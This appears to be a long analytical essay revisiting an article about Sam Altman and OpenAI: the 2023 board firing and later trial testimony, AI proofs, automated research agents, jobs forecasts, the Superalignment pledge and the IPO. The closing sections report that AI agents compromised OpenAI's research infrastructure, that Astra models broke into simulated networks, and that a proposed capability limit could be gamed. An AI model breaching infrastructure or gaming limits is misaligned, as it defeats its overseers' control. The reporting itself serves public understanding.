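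Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He said in court that he had supported Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and a new chairman, Bret Taylor, a former senior executive at Salesforce.

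On 21 November, before the crisis was over, Andersen joined two other Atlantic writers, Charlie Warzel and Karen Hao, on Thompson's panel for *Inside the OpenAI Meltdown*, an episode of the podcast Plain English. OpenAI was still refusing to explain the firing, so the panel could offer only theories. Hao's began with ChatGPT. The next day, in an interview with Tech Policy Press, she discussed *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic report that traced the crisis to the chatbot's release and the strain it had put on the company. But OpenAI was already divided by 2019, when Altman described its factions as "tribes" in an email to staff.

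### Why the board fired him

Toner explained the board's reasons at length in a podcast interview in May 2024, and returned to them in a video deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Ortutay and O'Brien quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. In 2024 she said that he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had brought the directors screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation.

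Sutskever and Murati described similar problems inside the company. Sutskever's memo on Altman opens with a list of alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". He testified that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. Murati, who had given Sutskever some of his material, testified that Altman sowed distrust and "chaos" among the senior staff, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

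Many of the complaints, taken individually, are ordinary ones about a difficult boss. For instance, Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. Shear denied at the time that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Both points favour the view that the crisis was about honesty and management.

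But some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety. In December 2022, according to internal records and interviews that reporters published in 2026, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several features of the upcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users adapt the model to particular tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. An employee then told McCauley that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without finishing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned this in hours of briefings. In 2023 he apparently told Murati that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety approval, citing OpenAI's chief lawyer. When Murati checked, the lawyer said he was "confused" about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI has since said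 the matter was "not a big deal".

Hao based a May 2025 Atlantic article on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's summary of it, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, says Altman seemed to be trying to get around safety processes to move faster. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". By then Sutskever thought AGI was close, which made his doubts about Altman more urgent.

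The two explanations therefore overlap a good deal. Directors cannot test a model themselves, so they rely on the chief executive to tell them whether the company has followed its own rules. If they stop believing him, they can no longer do their job, even if they don't object to any particular release. Sutskever made a similar point in court. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports his view that an organisation cannot reach any grand goal if its executives lack correct information. The evidence best supports the view that the board acted because it did not trust Altman, and that this distrust mattered so much to the board because of what OpenAI was building.

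Two other explanations look weaker. News reports in the week of the firing linked it to Q*, a research project whose system could reportedly do grade-school mathematics. A sudden breakthrough does not fit well with Sutskever's year of deliberation. Rivalry may have played a larger part, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. But Sutskever's doubts began earlier, and rivalry would not explain why Toner and McCauley voted as they did.

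### Altman's reply, the review and the trial

Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. On the witness stand he called himself honest and trustworthy, criticised the way the board had removed him and spoke of "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He has also told reporters that the complaints stem from his tendency to avoid conflict too much, especially early in his career. This could plausibly explain how a person might tell different colleagues different things without planning to deceive anyone, but it would have done little to reassure directors who needed accurate information.

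Others criticised the board's competence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that the firing was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear explanation of Altman's supposed lack of candour. Even Sutskever said that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. These criticisms are good reasons to think the board handled the removal badly, but they do not settle whether it was right about Altman.

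The departing directors had made an investigation a condition of leaving, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, with Taylor and Summers overseeing. In March 2024 the company announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published no report, only about 800 words that acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". People involved later told reporters that the lawyers never wrote a report and had instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Some of them thought the inquiry had concentrated on finding clear crimes and had paid little attention to Altman's honesty. Taylor called the review thorough and independent and said no formal written report was needed. Some of the lawyers also defended it as careful and comprehensive. But without a written account of the evidence, outsiders cannot check the conclusion, which is also narrow, because conduct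 can be dishonest without requiring dismissal.

Musk's lawsuit produced far more evidence but also left open whether the board was right to fire Altman. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a money-making company. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury decided that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not decide whether the allegations were true (The Decoder, 2026). Musk announced that he would appeal. Even a verdict on the allegations would not have settled whether the firing was justified, because the court was not asked to decide that.

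The testimony remains useful, although nearly every witness had an interest. Toner had lost her seat in the dispute, and Taylor, who told the court that Altman had been forthright with him, got his seat after close talks between Altman and Nadella. Sutskever runs a competing company, but he also owns about $7 billion of OpenAI stock, so he had little to gain from damaging its chief executive. The main allegations do not rest on memory alone, since the memos date from 2023 and quote messages written at the time.

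### Rereading the article

Andersen presents Altman and Sutskever as partners with different temperaments who both imagine a world of shared abundance. If Sutskever's testimony is accurate, he was already thinking about removing Altman when Andersen interviewed him in April 2023, though he was unlikely to tell a journalist. Several of Andersen's other interviewees also took opposite sides. Murati, who talked to Andersen about GPT-4's manipulative dating advice, contributed to the memos, while Brockman and Pachocki resigned when the board fired Altman.

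The article contains some signs of the disagreement, though Andersen does not treat them as a conflict. He notes that Sutskever had recently shifted his work to alignment, and he quotes Brockman saying of GPT-4, "Every day it's sitting idle is a day lost for humanity". Brockman's enthusiasm is less appealing in light of an email that Jan Leike, later Sutskever's partner in the Superalignment programme, sent to directors after the model's release. Leike wrote that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

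The more serious omission is the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* describes OpenAI's nonprofit structure but mentions the board only once, to note that Musk had left it. The power of dismissal was the main formal check on Altman inside the company, and it bears directly on Andersen's argument that no single person should steer such a technology. If he had discussed it, he would have had to explain why it was not enough. In November, the directors could not use it against the combined opposition of the staff, Microsoft and the investors. Andersen's distrust of OpenAI's founding charter looks better supported now than it did when he wrote.

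Altman's account of ChatGPT's release has held up less well. He said the release gave the public notice, but OpenAI's board was not told about it beforehand. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, but she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping it oversee him. Daily Journal reported that Toner saw the episode as part of a wider pattern of secrecy. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner's testimony agrees with hers on this point.

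The usual defense of OpenAI's not consulting the board is that nobody at the company thought of ChatGPT as a major launch. *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote, accepts that OpenAI meant it as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview" and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model the company's other customers were already using widely. The defense is reasonable, but it undermines what Altman told Andersen. If OpenAI expected the release to attract little attention, it can hardly have made it to warn the world. Altman may well have believed in gradual release as a general policy, but he seems to have started describing ChatGPT as a warning after it became a success.

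The later testimony affects how much weight to give claims for which Altman is the only source, such as the one about the withheld model. It does not refute Andersen's judgement that Altman seemed sincere, because a person can have good intentions and still mislead colleagues.

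## What became of the forecasts and promises by December 2026

The forecasts Altman and Sutskever gave Andersen about the technology have held up well, in one case better than a more cautious forecast OpenAI made later. The promises about money and computing power have held up much worse.

### Mathematics and Altman's mark for AGI

Altman told Andersen that a scientific breakthrough by a general AI would signal the arrival of AGI. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. OpenAI's case studies of GPT-5 from the same month described it as a useful assistant that needed expert oversight and sometimes invented citations or proofs.

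The significant results came in October 2026. On the 26th, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A wave that starts out irregular can form a very high peak at a single instant. According to the conjecture, the wave must be smoother on average over a stretch of time than at its worst moment, by a specific amount. The proof also settles two other central problems of mathematical analysis. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI announced the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

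On the same day, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. A computer receives a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Researchers had found faster methods, but each added variable still multiplied the number of steps by some fixed factor, and the hypothesis held that this was unavoidable. OpenAI's AI disproved it by showing that the exponent in the number of steps can grow more slowly than n. The new method may still be far too slow for large puzzles, so the more famous question of P versus NP remains open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this proof, too, came with a Lean check and that researchers posted simpler versions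 within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, based on an algorithm that one of its models had found on 16 October without human input.

These results meet Altman's standard, at least in mathematics. They are important, and the models could not have copied them from training data because nobody had found them before. Altman also wanted AI to explain nature, which usually requires testing claims by experiment as well as checking proofs. Checking matters in mathematics too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

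Altman's idea that a breakthrough would signal general ability looks weaker, because AI settled famous conjectures before it became reliable at some of its developers' routine engineering. In the same month, OpenAI's research agents succeeded at only about 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

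Andersen asked Sutskever whether language models could be as accurate as Wikipedia within two years, and Sutskever said he "wouldn't rule it out". Pachocki expected only gradual progress. The two years ended in spring 2025, and GPT-5, which came out that August, still made up references, so Pachocki's forecast was closer.

### Models that have read only old books

Altman had wanted to try Andersen's Darwin test, and researchers have since trained several models only on old texts. *Introducing talkie*, from April 2026, describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, trained on English text from before 1931. Alec Radford, who found the sentiment neuron that Andersen described, helped make it. An earlier prototype, GPT-1914, was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914, at a cost of about $1,440. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without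 Anachronism?* (2025) found that GPT-1914 imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model but made less sense.

None of these models could be given a fair Darwin test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several English models whose training texts end between 1875 and 1930. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, so even the model with the earliest cutoff could have been trained on text about his theory. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model with an early enough cutoff, but it works in classical Chinese, and its makers were testing whether the cutoff worked, not whether the model could discover anything.

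*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why the cutoff matters. It tested a modern model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, drawn from three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model had to choose which explanation reinterpreted the existing facts. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names in place, but only 48 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, when the names were disguised. It seems to have been remembering the history of science rather than judging the ideas. The test was small and the model far from the strongest available, but the same doubt will apply to any modern model that "rediscovers" evolution. The October proofs avoid this problem, but Andersen wanted to test whether a model could see familiar facts in a new way, which is a different skill from proving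 a theorem, so his question is still open.

### The automated organization

OpenAI is now trying to automate its own research, one part of what Sutskever's autonomous corporation would do. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

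OpenAI's next report, in November, estimated how often its agents finish delegated tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed. By October the agents were working a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and most researchers regularly had at least four agents running at once.

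This resembles Sutskever's corporation of cooperating AIs in scale and speed. The main difference is that, by OpenAI's account, people are still in charge. The company wrote in September that they set research priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model, came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

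The work that people still do also limits how much research can speed up. If agents did four-fifths of the work instantly, research would go at most five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. Measured gains so far are smaller. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

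Sutskever gave no date for the AI corporation he described, so it cannot be called late. But even the automated researcher planned for 2028 is supposed to work under human supervision and would not manufacture anything. His comparison of the corporation to 50 Apples or Googles cannot yet be judged.

### Jobs

Altman told Andersen that jobs would definitely go away, but he did not say how many or when. At a conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since ChatGPT's launch and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He added that the danger might still be real.

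As part of his explanation, he described letting an AI answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI" and then going back to answering some himself, because people care about dealing with a person. That fits his guess in 2023 that people would always prefer a human for some work. But employees who want to hear from their chief executive may not mind whether a human answers at a call centre.

Anthropic's leaders are more worried. That same week, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question.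 Altman spoke while OpenAI was preparing to go public, when predicting mass unemployment would have been awkward, and Anthropic's warnings also advertise how powerful its product is.

The American data support Altman's later view for now. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, HRD America reported. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off each month. The count is also uncertain, since a former Microsoft executive told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any cut. In May, Axios cited Stanford researchers who found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 had come mostly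 in the sectors least exposed to AI, the reverse of what was implied by Felten's study, which Andersen used.

Unemployment could be low even while people struggle to find a first job, because a company can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off. Amodei's warning could also still come true by 2030. Altman's original statement gave no number or date, so it may never be possible to show that it was wrong.

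It is also too early to judge his forecast that the marginal cost of intelligence would fall close to zero within ten years. So far, cheaper AI has not led to smaller bills. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. These figures do not refute Altman, because a task can get cheaper while people buy far more of it, but they suggest that the best AI will not feel free to its users any time soon.

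### The 20 percent pledge

The promise OpenAI most clearly failed to keep in spirit was its pledge to Superalignment, which Andersen reported as 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured "to date". The amount was based on what OpenAI had in July 2023, and the wording didn't specify how to spread it over the programme's four years. The pledge was therefore smaller than the fifth of the company's computing that many people took it to mean. An even spread would give the team 5 percent of the 2023 total each year, or 2.5 percent of OpenAI's capacity if that capacity doubled.

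In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never came close to receiving the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. People who had worked on or with the team later told reporters that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. That figure might technically be consistent with the pledge if OpenAI's computing power had grown fast enough, but this would be a strange defence of a programme that OpenAI had presented as a major commitment to the hardest technical problem it faced.

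Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months after launching it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI said that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but neither he nor OpenAI explained the missing computing power in these replies.

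Spreading safety researchers through a company can make sense if it gives them influence over the models people use, but it makes a promise of dedicated resources much harder to check. OpenAI has kept the research idea and now argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. The programme's four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself and remains aligned.

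### Profit caps and the stock market

OpenAI capped investors' returns until October 2025. Under the original rule, an early investor whose dollar grew to $1,000 would have kept $100, and the other $900 would have gone to the nonprofit. A restructuring that month turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders, and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, the right to appoint the company's directors, and a claim to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

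The Foundation may do better this way if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, because it owns a large stake whether or not any investor reaches a cap. But if AGI produces almost unlimited wealth, which is the case the founders introduced the cap for, investors would now keep far more.

Altman also told Andersen that he was unwilling to take OpenAI public, and quoted advice never to hand control of a company to "cokeheads on Wall Street". By October 2025 he was calling a share offering the most likely path, given how much capital OpenAI needed. On 8 June 2026 the company said it had confidentially filed paperwork for one. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes its explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." OpenAI had not decided on the timing and said that some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company.

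The reasons for waiting have varied since then. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in late June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September he ruled out a 2026 listing and said OpenAI had to meet "this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment". Both motives could be real. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its current private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. OpenAI is still private, so Altman has not yet gone past the limit he set, but he has plainly abandoned it.

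### Sutskever's change of mind about release

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They announced that the company's one goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that it would do nothing else until it had built one. This plan ruled out iterative deployment, which protected the researchers from pressure to ship products but would also have given the public none of the advance notice that Altman considered important.

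By November 2025, Sutskever had moderated this view, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on AI being deployed "incrementally and in advance". He argued that very powerful AI is hard to imagine, so people need to see it before they will take it seriously. He still saw advantages in staying out of the commercial race, but he said that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. Altman had made a similar argument to Andersen about ChatGPT. Sutskever's change of view is better evidence for gradual release than Altman's own word, since Sutskever had built a company on the opposite plan.

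### How OpenAI restricts its strongest models

In 2023, Sandhini Agarwal told Andersen that GPT-4's testers had not let it see or edit its own code. "It would have to hack OpenAI," she said. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This was much closer to the hack Agarwal described than anything GPT-4 did, although it is different from a model rewriting itself.

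On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down the system in which its models run code during training. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In August it found early signs that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules, and moved work on the model to more secure research environments. The company now says it requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, whereas in 2023 it described safety testing mainly as a step between training and release.

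OpenAI later released Astra to the public with safeguards. Tests reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December show why those safeguards matter. With them off and nobody defending the network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The public also can no longer see everything OpenAI's strongest systems can do by using its products, since the mathematics of 6 October came from an internal model. Some of the notice that Altman wanted to give now has to come from the company's own reports.

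In September, Jakub Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In 2023 they had suggested limiting how fast capability grows each year. The newer plan is better because it makes progress depend on evidence of safety instead of the passage of time.

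Any such limit needs a measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered on 4 December to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

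In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning for that class of model fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed capacity to other models. An agreement that limits only the strongest systems would also have to specify what developers may do with the computers it leaves idle.
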